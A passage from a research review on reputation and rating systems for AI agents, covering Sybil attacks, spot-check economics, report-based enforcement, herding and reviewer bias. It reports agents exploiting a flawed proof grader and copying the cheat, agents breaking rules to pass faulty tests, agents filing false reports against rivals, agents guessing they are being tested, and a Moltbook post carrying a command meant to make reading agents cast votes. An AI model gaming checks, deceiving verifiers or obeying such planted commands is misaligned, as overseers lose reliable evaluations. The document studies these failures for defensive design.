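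Krishanamachari and Rajesh also prove a limit on how much a clique can gain from usage alone, but it is a weak one. If s is the clique's share of the starting trust, and a fraction α of trust follows the calls at each step, the clique's share of the usage score can be as high as

α + (1 − α)s.

By default, every account receives equal starting trust, so an attacker can raise s by opening more accounts. If α = 0.85, a common choice for this kind of recursion, and 900 of 1,000 accounts are fake, the limit is 98.5%. The fake accounts receive at least 13.5% even if no honest agent calls them. The limit offers little protection unless starting trust goes to verified agents, which again requires someone to verify them.

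### Newcomers, privacy and liars who can pay

The most common objection is that costly identities keep honest newcomers out. Under Anduin, a buyer with no payment history sees no ratings. Other buyers see no rating for a new provider until someone who has paid at least one of the same providers as they have pays it. Ramji and colleagues suggest that new buyers start from a curated list, which brings back a central authority. Prost's own design, MagMell, puts new identities on probation and scores each agent by the weakest of several signals. In simulations, networks of fake identities lost rank under this rule, but the ranking of honest accounts also matched their quality less closely.

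An entry fee would spare newcomers the distrust, but Friedman and Resnick show that no single fee suits everyone. In their example, poor players feel the full fee, while rich ones feel only a hundredth of it. A fee must exceed 100 to stop a rich player from defecting and buying a new name. No poor player would pay that, because players stay for ten rounds on average and earn only about 10 in total from cooperating. Agents' owners probably differ at least as much in wealth, since some are hobbyists and others are large companies.

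Another objection is that identity checks threaten privacy. Xiong and colleagues' method works only because anyone can trace where a wallet's money came from. An honest owner who uses a separate wallet for each client to keep their business confidential would look like a Sybil group.

Friedman and Resnick propose a compromise in which each person gets one permanent pseudonym per community. The person proves their identity to an intermediary and submits an encrypted pseudonym. The intermediary checks that the person has not had one before, then signs the encrypted pseudonym without being able to read it. The person then removes the encryption, and the signature remains valid. Other members can see that the pseudonym is genuine, but even the intermediary doesn't know whose it is.

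This limit would prevent both whitewashing and Sybil attacks within that community, as long as nobody can obtain a second legal identity or borrow someone else's. For AI agents, the limit would have to apply to owners, because one owner can have good reasons to run hundreds of agents. All of an owner's agents would then share one vote, and a bad record earned by one agent would count against them all.

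The most serious objection is that making identities costly limits how many one party can afford but doesn't make their ratings honest. An agent with an excellent record can sell its endorsement, and on ERC-8004 an owner can transfer the whole identity, so a buyer can acquire the record too. A few well-established accounts may also be enough to do damage, and Microsoft has run a test with only three fake auditors.

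Verified identities don't guarantee independent judgement either, since a thousand agents with a thousand different owners may all run on the same model.

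## The view that ratings must be tied to outside checks

Most of the designs so far compare ratings with other ratings. If most raters share a mistake, or have agreed to approve one another's work, that comparison won't reveal the problem. Supporters of outside checks conclude that someone the operator trusts must sometimes examine the work itself. A teacher who has students grade one another's essays can regrade a few of them, and a marketplace can buy from a seller and inspect the goods.

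An operator that checked everything would not need ratings, so the practical questions are how few checks are enough and what happens when a check is wrong.

### How often an operator has to check

Suppose a rater gains g from a false rating, either because it harms a rival or because it saves the effort of reading. The operator checks each rating with probability p, and a rater caught in a false rating loses L. Its expected loss is p × L, so lying doesn't pay if

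p × L > g.

If marking down a rival is worth $1 and the penalty is $20, the operator has to check more than 5% of ratings.

This assumes that honest ratings always pass, but honest raters make mistakes. Suppose raters judge work correctly 80% of the time and the trusted assessment is always right. An honest rating then fails 20% of checks, while a rating that contradicts the rater's own impression fails 80%. Lying raises the chance of failing a check by only 60 percentage points, so the condition becomes p × 0.6 × L > g, and the operator has to check more than 8.3% of ratings. At that rate, honest raters lose an average of 33 cents per rating through their mistakes, and the operator has to pay them at least that much to keep them.

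A larger penalty would allow fewer checks. But Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Spot Check Equivalence*, point out that pay can't fall below zero in most real applications, which rules out very harsh penalties. An AI agent can lose only its deposit and the future value of its account. If new accounts are free, its owner can avoid any larger penalty by abandoning the account.

The operator could instead pay a $20 bonus for each rating that a check confirms. This gives the same incentive and costs an average of $1.33 per rating. Halving the checks and doubling the bonus would cost the same in bonuses, but each rater's income would depend more on luck.

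### What to pay for unchecked ratings

The operator also has to decide how to pay for the ratings it doesn't check. It could pay a flat amount or use peer prediction. Peer prediction draws on more information, so one might expect it to need fewer checks. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, prove that it often needs at least as many. (Gao had also led the candy experiment.)

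In their model, a rater can make the effort to judge quality or report an easily observed signal such as length. Under flat pay, a rater's best choice doesn't depend on what the others do. The rater reads the work if the expected reward from checks outweighs the effort of reading. Under peer prediction, if the others report length, a rater that reads the work also loses the payments it would get for agreeing with them, so the checks have to make up for that loss too.

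The earlier example of Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule shows how large the difference can be. That rule pays honest raters 0.18 each, raters that all report length 0.50 each, and a lone honest rater among them 0. Suppose reading costs 0.03 and the operator applies the same rule to checked ratings, with the trusted assessment replacing the second rater. An honest rater then earns 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 when checked, and one that reports length earns 0.

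| Pay for unchecked ratings | What the checks have to achieve | Share to check |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | Honest rating pays best, whatever the others do | 10% |
| Peer prediction | Raters earn more if all are honest than if all report length | 56% |
| Peer prediction | A lone honest rater earns more than by reporting length like the rest | 66% |

The last figure comes from comparing what a lone honest rater earns on average, 0.30p − 0.03, with what a rater earns by reporting length, 0.50(1 − p).

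The general theorem applies only if the lazy arrangement would be stable and pay raters more than honesty does, even if reading took no effort and there were no checks. Gao and colleagues show that, under natural assumptions, every peer-prediction rule they knew of that needs no advance knowledge of raters' accuracy meets this condition. They also report that a grading system with spot checks and flat pay worked well over three years in a large class.

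Xu and colleagues reply that the condition assumes that peer prediction fails. In the model, all raters that make no effort see the same thing, so they agree perfectly. The model also fixes the size of the payments, although an operator could raise them and check less.

To see what happens without that perfect agreement, Xu and colleagues simulated raters whose careless ratings were random. They then asked what share of tasks an operator would have to check to motivate raters as well as peer prediction did with no checks. At a moderate level of effort, the operator would have to check slightly less than half of the tasks to match several of the peer prediction rules, and more than 60% to match two simple ones.

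The disagreement therefore depends mainly on whether careless raters agree with one another. Xu and colleagues accept that they often do, and give the example of people who judge a chatbot's answers by how authoritative they sound. Copies of one language model probably share more habits than a class of students does, so Gao and colleagues' assumption seems safer for AI agents. The simulations also assume that raters honestly report what they observe, so they test only for laziness.

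### Letting agents' reports decide what to check

Most ratings picked for random checks are fine. An operator could target its checks better by asking agents to report suspected violations, but agents can file false reports to get rid of competitors.

Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, simulated this problem in three settings. Agents marketed products on social media, competed to give users the better chatbot answer, or fished a shared lake. Each setting had rules, such as a ban on deceptive claims, and an agent earned nothing more once the system removed it. Half of the agents were bad actors. The researchers either trained them on unrelated harmful material, such as bad advice and insecure code, or prompted them to win at all costs, which in some versions included abusing the reports.

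At first, any report led to immediate removal. In the marketing and chatbot settings, the agents trained on harmful material filed many false reports, although nobody had trained them to do so, and good agents were removed almost as fast as bad ones. In the fishing setting, the same kind of agent reported mostly real violations. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that these agents had a selfish reason to be accurate there, because overfishing by others reduced their own catch.

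In a better design, called RepVote, a reporter's record helps decide whether the system investigates its claim. The record is a Beta score that starts with two imaginary valid reports and one invalid one:

reputation = (2 + valid) / (3 + valid + invalid)

1. A new agent therefore starts at 2/3.
2. When it reports another agent, the system adds the reporter's reputation to the target's suspicion score.
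3. When that score reaches 2/3, a small language model, the verifier, examines the target's recent actions. One report from a new agent is enough to trigger this.
4. If the verifier confirms the violation, the system removes the target and credits the reporters. If not, each reporter's count of invalid reports rises by one.

One false report lowers a new agent's reputation from 2/3 to 2/4, or 1/2. The agent's next report can't trigger an investigation unless another agent reports the same target. After two valid reports, its reputation returns to 4/6, or 2/3.

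An agent can exploit this by filing one false report for every two valid ones. A stricter version, EscRepVote, counts the first false report as three, the second as six and the third as nine. One false report then lowers a new agent's score to 1/3, and the agent needs six valid reports to recover. Out of 300 reports, an agent could file 100 false ones under RepVote without ending below 2/3, but only 9 under EscRepVote.

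Ye and Steinhardt compared both versions with simpler rules in 12 combinations of setting and type of bad actor. Their measure compares the numbers of violators and innocent agents each rule removed over 15 rounds. A score of 1 is no better than removing agents at random, and higher is better. The first three columns are for agents trained on harmful material.

| Rule | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishing | Lowest of 12 | Highest of 12 |
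|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove every reported agent | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 | 3.14 |
| Verify every report | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 0.92 | 5.07 |
| Verify, and remove false reporters | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 0.72 | 6.83 |
| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.41 | **7.65** | 1.25 | **7.65** |
| EscRepVote | **2.76** | **2.39** | 4.47 | **1.77** | 4.47 |

Removing false reporters worked best when the researchers had explicitly told bad actors to abuse the reports, because those agents lied so often. But this rule also removed good agents for a single mistake, and it did worse than chance in one setting. EscRepVote had the best worst-case result, and in 8 of the 12 combinations it needed less verification than checking every report. An operator that doesn't know what kind of bad actors to expect would probably prefer EscRepVote.

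The simulations leave out some obvious attacks. The population was fixed, so no agent could escape a low reputation by whitewashing. Violations that nobody reports go unpunished. No agent tried to deceive the verifier, a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, even though every rule except the first depends on its verdicts.

### A swarm that found a flaw in its grader

*A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*, a September 2026 paper from Google DeepMind, describes what can happen when agents do learn to deceive the check. It covers 100 agents that tried to prove 71 mathematical conjectures in Lean, a language that lets software verify each step of a proof. Clark reports in *Import AI 472*, an issue of a newsletter on AI research, that the agents' instructions forbade cheating. Whenever an automated grader accepted a proof, the system added it to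 a library that all the agents could study and closed the problem to the other agents.

The swarm solved 37 problems honestly in the first hour. Then one agent found a way to make the grader accept proofs that didn't prove the conjecture. Other agents found its accepted work in the library and copied the method. Within 27 minutes, the grader had accepted false solutions to the remaining 34 problems.

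Clark gives the paper's breakdown of the agents:

- 9% used the exploit and disregarded the instructions.
- 5% hesitated or refused at first and then joined in.
- 24% refused and tried to expose the cheating.
- 62% never noticed it.

The converts started cheating for two main reasons. They saw fake proofs pass and concluded that the threat of disqualification was a bluff. They also kept losing problems to agents that cheated with a fraction of the effort. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, the behaviour recurred in independent runs.

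The whistleblowers correctly identified the fake proofs, but this did not affect the outcome. They messaged other agents, posted public warnings and filed reports through a feedback channel, which The Next Web says nobody monitored during the run. They could not dispute an accepted proof, remove it from the library or penalise the agent responsible for it.

In this case, the peers were right and the official check was wrong. An operator that lets an automated check overrule every peer rating also discards the evidence that the check has failed.

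A follow-up paper from Google DeepMind, *AI Agents Can Self-Govern*, gave agents the missing tools. EconoTimes' *AI Agents Caught Every Fraudulent Proof Until Coalitions Captured Peer Juries* reports on more than 200 simulations, most with newer models. Between 44% and 50% of proofs were fraudulent when agents lacked the tools. Agents that had them retracted every fraudulent proof and expelled every offender, without punishing honest agents. But a dishonest bloc of about half the population could take over the juries that decided on sanctions, though independent juries resisted this better.

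### What an "accepted" label does to other agents

The swarm's library both endorsed the fake proofs and showed other agents how to make them. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tried to separate these effects in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents solved programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed. The instructions forbade writing code only to pass the test and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete as specified.

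When agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, worked alone, 7% broke the rule. In teams with a shared record of past submissions, 94% of those that saw a teammate's cheat labelled "accepted" cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. After a single accepted cheat, GPT-4.1's rate rose from 9% to 86%, and GPT-5.6 Terra's rose from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

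Accepting a cheat increased copying much more than rejecting it reduced copying. Most agents still copied a cheat marked "rejected" in the record. When the record showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance, 68% copied the cheat, compared with 96% when the acceptance stood. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them (34%) still cheated.

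Vaid offers two explanations. One is that agents treat the label as permission, and they did often cite it in their written reasoning. The other is that the record shows agents a method. A label can withdraw the permission, but the code remains visible, and any agent can run it and see that it passes. This suggests that an operator should remove bad work from view instead of just marking it down, though Vaid has not tested whether removal would stop the spread.

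Cheating also spread without any labels. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents were always honest. The share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

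Some of this may not have been imitation. In a separate experiment, seeing six honest teammates fail the test raised cheating from 0% to 14%. The cheating also didn't last in the networks, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the next problem. But when a single conversation covered both problems, 70% of agents that had seen cheating accepted went on to cheat on the second, compared with 32% of those that hadn't.

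Warnings from honest agents helped if they came early enough. In the networks, warnings held cheating to 12% instead of 30%. In small teams, after one warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, but 82% did when it was already recorded as accepted. The whistleblowers in Google DeepMind's swarm faced the same difficulty because the grader had accepted the fake proofs before anyone objected.

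These experiments probably overstate how much cheating an ordinary faulty check would cause. Honest code could never pass the check, so agents had an unusually strong reason to cheat. Every task was a programming problem, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat.

### Where good checks are hardest to get

A single trusted assessment can test every rater of the same work, which keeps costs down, but checks can still cost more than the work is worth. Payments on x402 are typically one cent, so checking one purchase in twenty at a dollar per check would cost five times as much as the purchases themselves.

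To deter reviewers from sabotaging good work, an operator also has to check some of the work they reject. At Agents4Science, human experts saw only the papers that the AI reviewers had scored highest, so they could catch undeserved praise but not a reviewer that had marked down a good paper.

Raters may also learn to recognise checks. The Next Web reports that one agent in the swarm guessed that the open problems were there to test its honesty. A rater that can tell which items have known answers can pass the checks by rating only those items honestly, so an operator should choose what to check after collecting the ratings.

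Harder work needs more checks because trusted assessors also make mistakes. If the assessor in the example with a $20 penalty is right only 70% of the time, honest ratings pass 62% of checks and false ones pass 38%. The gap shrinks from 60 percentage points to 24, so the operator has to check 21% of ratings instead of 8.3%. If the assessor has a known bias, such as a preference for long papers, the checks reward raters for sharing it.

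This problem is acute in scientific research. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) says the biggest question for policymakers and science funders is how to validate the coming wave of AI-generated ideas. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) warns that agents can produce scientific claims at scale without a matching increase in reliable scrutiny. It proposes that the operators of such agents earn credits for adequate reviews and spend them to submit papers. The number of reviews would then grow with submissions, but someone would still have to judge whether each review was adequate.

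## Do AI raters follow the crowd more than people do?

Hiding earlier ratings has a drawback, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how readily raters follow the ratings they see. In Hashemi and colleagues' repeat of Music Lab, the closest test with language models, most models followed the crowd much more than people had, but the most capable ones came close to the human level.

### Music Lab with 168,480 agents

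Hashemi and colleagues had populations of agents recommend songs, with each population running on one of 13 models. The researchers made 48 new songs with a music generator, so no model could have learned from its training data which ones were popular. The agents couldn't hear the songs and worked from titles and lyrics. The researchers gave each agent an age, a gender, a country and two favourite genres to vary their tastes.

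Each agent took one turn:

1. It saw all 48 titles and picked exactly four.
2. It read the lyrics of those four and decided whether to recommend each one to others.

Each model had 17 separate worlds. In one, 1,440 agents saw no earlier choices, which gave an independent baseline. In eight worlds of 720 agents, the titles appeared in random order beside the number of recommendations each song had received so far. In eight more, agents also saw these counts, but the most recommended songs came first. The counts started at zero and appeared at both steps, so a popular song could attract more readers and also be judged more favourably.

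The researchers used two main measures. The first, divergence, compares a world with the independent baseline:

D = sum over all songs of p × ln(p / q)

Here p is a song's share of all recommendations in that world and q is its share in the independent world. The researchers added half a recommendation to every count so that no share was zero. If the two sets of shares are identical, D is 0. Suppose there are only two songs, with shares of 60% and 40% in the independent world. D is 0.02 if the first song's share rises to 70%, and 0.23 if it rises to 90%.

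The second measure, unpredictability, compares worlds with one another:

U = average of |p₁ − p₂| over all songs and all pairs of worlds

Here p₁ and p₂ are the same song's shares in two worlds, and eight worlds make 28 pairs. For the independent baseline, the researchers compared random halves of the population instead.

### How far the agents strayed

Seeing the counts changed what all 13 populations recommended. Mean divergence was about nine times the human level when agents saw the counts in random order and about four times when the list was sorted by count.

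With sorted lists, U averaged 0.0239, compared with 0.0028 between random halves of the independent populations. With 48 songs, multiplying U by 24 gives the share of recommendations that would have to move to other songs for two worlds to match, which was about 57% with sorted lists and 7% without counts. So which songs succeeded depended heavily on what happened to come first in each world.

The first 30 agents in a world had a lot of influence. The table gives two correlations for each of nine populations in worlds with sorted lists. One is between a song's share among the first 30 agents and its share among all later agents. The other is between a song's share in these worlds and its share in the independent world. The index is a composite score for general capability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

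| Population | Capability index | First 30 and later agents | Sorted and independent worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (Music Lab) | – | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 39 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5 | 35 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 21 | 0.88 | 0.32 |
| GPT-4o | 11 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4o mini | 7 | 0.99 | 0.15 |
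| Gemma 3 4B | 1 | 1.00 | 0.12 |

Early choices are evidence of herding when they predict later choices better than independent preferences do. A high correlation with the first 30 agents isn't enough, because agents that run on one model tend to like the same songs, so the first 30 would partly predict the rest even if nobody saw any counts. Early choices were the better predictor for all 13 models when the lists were sorted and for 12 when the order was random. Among people, they were the better predictor only when the lists were sorted. When people saw counts but the songs were in random order, the first 30 people's choices predicted later ones poorly (0.32), while independent preferences predicted them well (0.74).

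Agents also didn't self-correct as consistently as people, who did so in 15 of Music Lab's 16 worlds. Some of the agents' worlds moved towards the independent ranking over time and others moved away from it, and with sorted lists the average change was close to zero. Part of this may be a ceiling effect, because a population that stays close to the independent ranking, as GPT-5's did, has little to correct. That doesn't explain the result for Gemma 3 4B, which strayed further. Hashemi and colleagues also note that agents might still correct themselves in longer runs.

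### Do more capable models herd less?

Five of the 13 models were reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. The other eight diverged 2.4 times as far as these five when counts appeared in random order, and 3.2 times as far with sorted lists. With sorted lists, GPT-5 almost matched the human level of divergence, while Gemma 3 4B diverged more than eight times as far as GPT-5. Three reasoning models (GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6) were slightly more predictable than people with sorted lists, but all 13 models were less predictable than people with random order.

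Divergence fell as the capability index rose, with a rank correlation of −0.85 for sorted lists and −0.55 for random order. With only 13 models, the second figure could just about be due to chance. But Gemma 3 27B, which is larger and somewhat more capable than Gemma 3 4B, diverged more than any other model when counts appeared in random order. GPT-4o stayed much closer to its independent preferences than its index score would suggest. The models also differ in size, training and developer, so capability itself may not be what reduces herding.

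The earlier findings that Hashemi and colleagues review are mixed. Weng and colleagues (2025) found that larger models were more independent when shown other agents' answers before replying, while Perez and colleagues (2023) found that larger models agreed more with their users' stated opinions. Hussain and Nielbo (2026) tested ways of making 23 models less conformist and found that models that better resisted wrong peers were generally also less willing to accept correct ones. A model that ignores the crowd is therefore not necessarily a better rater. Reasoning improved both resistance to wrong peers and acceptance of correct ones on questions that a model could work out, but the trade-off remained on some harder questions and questions of fact.

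Developers have since released stronger models than any in this experiment. If the trend continues, those models will herd less on a task as simple as recommending songs. Hashemi and colleagues expect the same, but warn that harder tasks, conversation between agents and rewards for conformity could increase herding. Newer models may also differ widely from one another, as they did in Vaid's experiments on copied cheating. Copying a method that works is different from copying a rating, but those differences suggest that operators should test the particular model they use.

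### Why the human comparison is uncertain

Hashemi and colleagues compare new results from agents with data that Salganik and colleagues collected from people about twenty years ago. They list several differences between the two experiments and treat the human figures as a rough benchmark.

Some of the differences could exaggerate the agents' herding. People listened to the songs, which probably gave them a stronger reaction of their own than lyrics give an agent. People also downloaded songs for themselves, whereas agents decided what to recommend to others. Agents therefore had more reason to follow earlier recommendations, which are reasonable evidence of what others like. When the order was random, people saw the songs in a grid and may have skimmed past many of the counts, while agents read a single list and received every count as text.

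However, even without any counts, people strongly favoured songs near the top of a list, presumably because reading 48 titles is tedious. Most models had little or no such preference. Some of the apparent human herding in the sorted lists was therefore probably a habit of starting at the top, which may be why the gap between agents and people was smaller there than with random order. Hashemi and colleagues suggest testing this by putting the least popular songs first. Raters that follow position would then favour unpopular songs, while raters that follow the counts would look further down the list.

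Agents also had to pick exactly four songs, about the average that people chose to try, and an agent can't recommend a song it hasn't read. When the researchers repeated the sorted-list worlds with 12 picks instead of four, mean divergence fell from 1.19 to 0.75, and it fell for every model. The worlds still differed greatly. To make two of them match, 48% of recommendations would have to move, down from 57% with four picks. Between random halves of the new independent populations, the figure was 4%.

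More reading therefore brought agents closer to their independent preferences, but early choices still decided much of the outcome. The experiment doesn't show how much assigning work to raters would help, because popularity could affect both steps and the researchers didn't test removing the counts from only one.

### Votes on Moltbook

Outside the laboratory, voting on Moltbook appears at first to show extreme herding. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) studied the site's first 12 days and found that the top 1% of accounts received 97% of all upvotes. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every account has the same amount and close to 1 if one account has nearly everything, was 0.99 for upvotes received and 0.60 for posts written.

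The first quarter of accounts to post received a median of 21 upvotes each and a mean of 1,692, compared with a median of 1 and a mean of 1.9 for the last quarter. Early votes attracting later ones could explain this gap, but Price and colleagues point out that late arrivals also had less time to collect votes, and that early accounts may have had more skilled operators, better posts, help from the platform or less competition.

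The feed may also have concentrated the votes. The Decoder's *Moltbook, the 'thriving' social network for AI agents* reports that security researchers at Zenity Labs found that some posts stayed at the top of the "hot" feed for more than 17 days, although the ranking was supposed to favour fresh ones. Agents that came back every half hour kept seeing the same posts, so even agents that judged them independently would have added to the concentration.

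Zerhoudi and colleagues found that an author's karma was the best predictor of whether a post would get any response, ahead of the post's length and everything else they measured. Agents with more than 1,000 karma got a response to 96% of their posts. Other agents may have been deferring to status, but karma comes from earlier votes, so the same agents may just have kept writing posts that others liked. Neither explanation easily accounts for the agent with the most karma, which had about 235,000 and had written four posts.

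One pattern looks different from the human one. On Reddit, upvotes grow roughly in proportion to the number of comments, so a discussion ten times as large gets about ten times as many upvotes. On Moltbook, upvotes grow with the number of comments raised to the power 0.79, so the larger discussion gets only about six times as many. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* tests four explanations:

- Large discussions attract more downvotes.
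- Votes follow the author's standing.
- Upvotes stop arriving before comments do.
- Contentious threads draw replies but no approval.

None of them accounted for the pattern. Downvotes, for example, made up only 0.31% of 13.5 million votes, far too few to matter.

A site rule may be part of the answer. According to The Decoder, a second vote on a post cancels the first, so an agent that returns to a thread can comment every time but can never add a second upvote. Whatever the cause, upvotes on Moltbook don't snowball as fast as comments do. That counts somewhat against the idea that agents upvote whatever is already popular, but doesn't rule it out, since upvotes may also snowball, only more slowly than comments.

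Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute weak voting to the agents' checklist, which didn't mention it. Around 1 March, the site rewrote the checklist to tell agents to upvote everything they enjoyed. The share of comments with at least one upvote rose only from 4.4% to 4.8%, and the equivalent share of posts fell slightly. These early results give the explanation little support, but the data end a few days after the change, so agents may have responded later.

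### A post that predicted its own success

In early February 2026, an account called SelfOrigin wrote a Moltbook post saying that it "will get a lot of upvotes and will become #1", and the post reached the top of the site's ranking. In the post, SelfOrigin apologised for tricking the agents that upvoted it. In *We sent an undercover agent to lurk on Moltbook*, Spinner and Illingworth recorded 26,729 upvotes and 124 downvotes. They think the post worked because agents respond to confident, direct claims.

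If they are right, agents can follow a crowd that doesn't exist yet, and hiding the real score would not protect a rating system from agents that call their own posts popular. But the votes may not have been real. The AI Times reports that SelfOrigin had also demonstrated a flaw in the site that let bots inflate their vote counts. The report is weak evidence for a serious charge, and it doesn't establish that SelfOrigin used the flaw on this post. Other accounts tried more direct methods. *When Agents Talk* (2026) includes a post headed "URGENT: Execute these 3 upvotes right now", followed by a command that would cast a vote from the account of any agent that ran it.

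### Unreliable counts and human hands

Two papers report conflicting vote counts for Moltbook. Price and colleagues found a post with 886,840 upvotes, almost five times the number of agents that posted or commented on the site in its first eight months. Zerhoudi and colleagues, whose data include the same 12 days, found no post with more than 7,858. Price and colleagues' averages imply more than 4 million upvotes on about 20,000 posts, while Zerhoudi and colleagues counted about 3.2 million on 1.3 million posts. The site may have removed fake votes in between, but neither paper explains the difference. In the later data, the top 1% of agents received 43.5% of upvotes, which is still very unequal but far below 97%.

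It is also unclear how many of the voters were acting on their own. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled the site's 1.5 million registered accounts. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to identify human steering from the timing of posts. An agent that follows its schedule should post at fairly even intervals, and a person who prompts it by hand will break the pattern. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% looked autonomous and 54.8% looked human-influenced. Li also traced six viral phenomena, such as an invented religion, and none clearly began with an autonomous agent.

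Li checked the method using a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect every account. Accounts with irregular rhythms made up 87.7% of those that posted in the first six hours after the restart, compared with 36.9% overall. This supports the view that people were paying close attention to those accounts. But irregular timing is weak evidence of human control. Zerhoudi and colleagues found it in 99 of the 100 most active agents that were still posting when their data ended, and many of those acted more than once a minute, in bursts too fast for a person to type. Li's method therefore probably counts some erratic scripts as people.

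Scripts also make it hard to tell whether agents follow the crowd. A script that upvotes a post from a hundred accounts looks the same in the public data as a hundred agents copying one another, because the data give only the total votes on each post, not who voted or what they saw beforehand. Li found that four accounts wrote 32% of all comments before the site intervened, and *Agents in the Wild* (2026) describes clusters of puppet accounts that a few operators seem to have run.

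Moltbook is therefore poor evidence on whether agents herd more than people. A better record survives from a public wiki that thousands of agents used in June 2026 to help one another pass a timed test. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) found that simple models in which agents copy what they can see reproduced most of the population's collective structure. However, those agents were writing pages and choosing names, not rating anything.

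### Does an author's status sway AI reviewers?

Raters that can't see a score may still defer to the author's reputation. *Justice in Judgment* (Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues, 2025) tested this with nine models and 252 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, half accepted and half rejected. Each model reviewed the same paper several times with only the author's details changed, so any consistent difference in the score must come from those details.

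The closest equivalent to a reputation score was the author's publication record, which the researchers described as either 100 publications at leading venues or none. The well-published author received the higher score in roughly 20% to 50% of comparisons, depending on the model, and the unpublished author rarely scored higher. Most models also favoured a senior researcher over an undergraduate.

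University rankings had a smaller effect on the final scores. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, which showed the largest gap, gave rejected papers a higher score under a highly ranked university in 26.9% of comparisons and under a lower-ranked one in 7.6%. The rest were ties. For Llama 3.1 70B, more than 95% of comparisons were ties.

Ties can hide a preference, because a reviewer that gives whole-number scores may lean towards one author without changing the score. The researchers also calculated each model's average score, weighting every possible score by the probability the model gave it. For accepted papers, Ministral 8B favoured the highly ranked university in 4.3% of comparisons by final score, but in 68.6% by weighted average. It favoured the lower-ranked university in 1.5% by final score and 26.6% by weighted average. These leanings may be tiny in any one review, but they would matter more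 in a system that averages many reviews or uses such probabilities as a training reward.

A university's status also changed some decisions. The model QwQ-32B raised 21.4% of the rejected papers above the acceptance threshold when they listed a highly ranked university, and 17.5% when they listed a lower-ranked one. Most of those reversals would have happened anyway, and the university's rank accounts for about four percentage points.

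So status sways AI reviewers, at least the older and mostly small ones in this test. No human reviewers judged the same papers, so the results can't show whether people are swayed less. Some deference may be sensible, since a long record is some evidence, though weak, that the next paper is good. But if a system already gives well-regarded authors more weight or a better place in the feed, deference from reviewers would count the same reputation twice.

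### What would settle the question

For a fair comparison, people and agents would have to do the same task. People would read the same 48 sets of lyrics in the same kind of list, pick four and decide which to recommend. If their choices also differed greatly from their independent ones, the ninefold gap would be mostly due to the experimental design. Including the newest models would show whether the most capable agents still differ from people.

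Researchers should also mix models within a population. In Hashemi and colleagues' experiment, all the agents in a world shared a model and so had similar tastes and weaknesses. On a real forum, a few agents that rely on their own judgement might stop a false lead from growing, or they might have no effect if most of the others follow the count regardless.

Finally, the task should have right answers. No song is the correct one to recommend, so divergence shows that agents changed their choices but not that they chose worse. Researchers could instead use mathematical proofs, some sound and some flawed, and test whether raters that see earlier verdicts are more or less accurate than raters that don't. They could also plant false verdicts and count how many raters it takes to overturn them. Hashemi and colleagues propose a similar test with scientific papers, to find out whether seeing earlier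 recommendations improves reviews or sets off runs of acceptances or rejections.

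## Does agreement among agents show that the work is good?

Suppose ten agents review a proof and all ten approve it. Each may have checked the argument and found that it holds. They may all miss the same kind of error, such as division by zero. Or two may have approved it and the other eight deferred to them. The ratings look the same in all three cases, but they are good evidence for the proof only if the reviewers reached their verdicts by checking it.

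Hiding the score prevents some deference, but agents also defer in discussions, where they see one another's answers and arguments.

### How much ten raters add to one

A standard formula from survey statistics converts a panel with correlated errors into an equivalent number of independent raters:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Averaging the ratings of n independent raters divides the variance of the error by n. If the raters' errors are correlated, the result is multiplied by 1 + (n − 1)r, which cancels much of the benefit. Here r is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if their mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they always err on the same items.

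If r = 0.8, ten raters count as 10/8.2, or about 1.22, independent raters. A hundred count as about 1.25, which is the limit (1/r) for a panel of any size.

Correlation between raters also makes a unanimous verdict weaker evidence. Suppose ten raters are each right 80% of the time. In 80% of cases they all form the same judgement, as copies of one model might, and in the rest they judge independently, so the correlation between any two raters is r = 0.8. When all ten agree, they are right 80.5% of the time, barely more often than a single rater. If they always judged independently, a unanimous verdict would be wrong about once in a million.

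*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured r for panels of AI judges that picked the better of two answers. The table covers 400 pairs of answers from RewardBench, a test set with an answer key.

| Panel | Judges | Error correlation | Effective number | Majority correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open-weight models | 5 | 0.20 | 2.77 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.41 | **93.3%** |
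| Those three and three Gemini models | 6 | 0.44 | 1.88 | 90.0% |
| All eleven | 11 | 0.19 | **3.83** | 91.5% |

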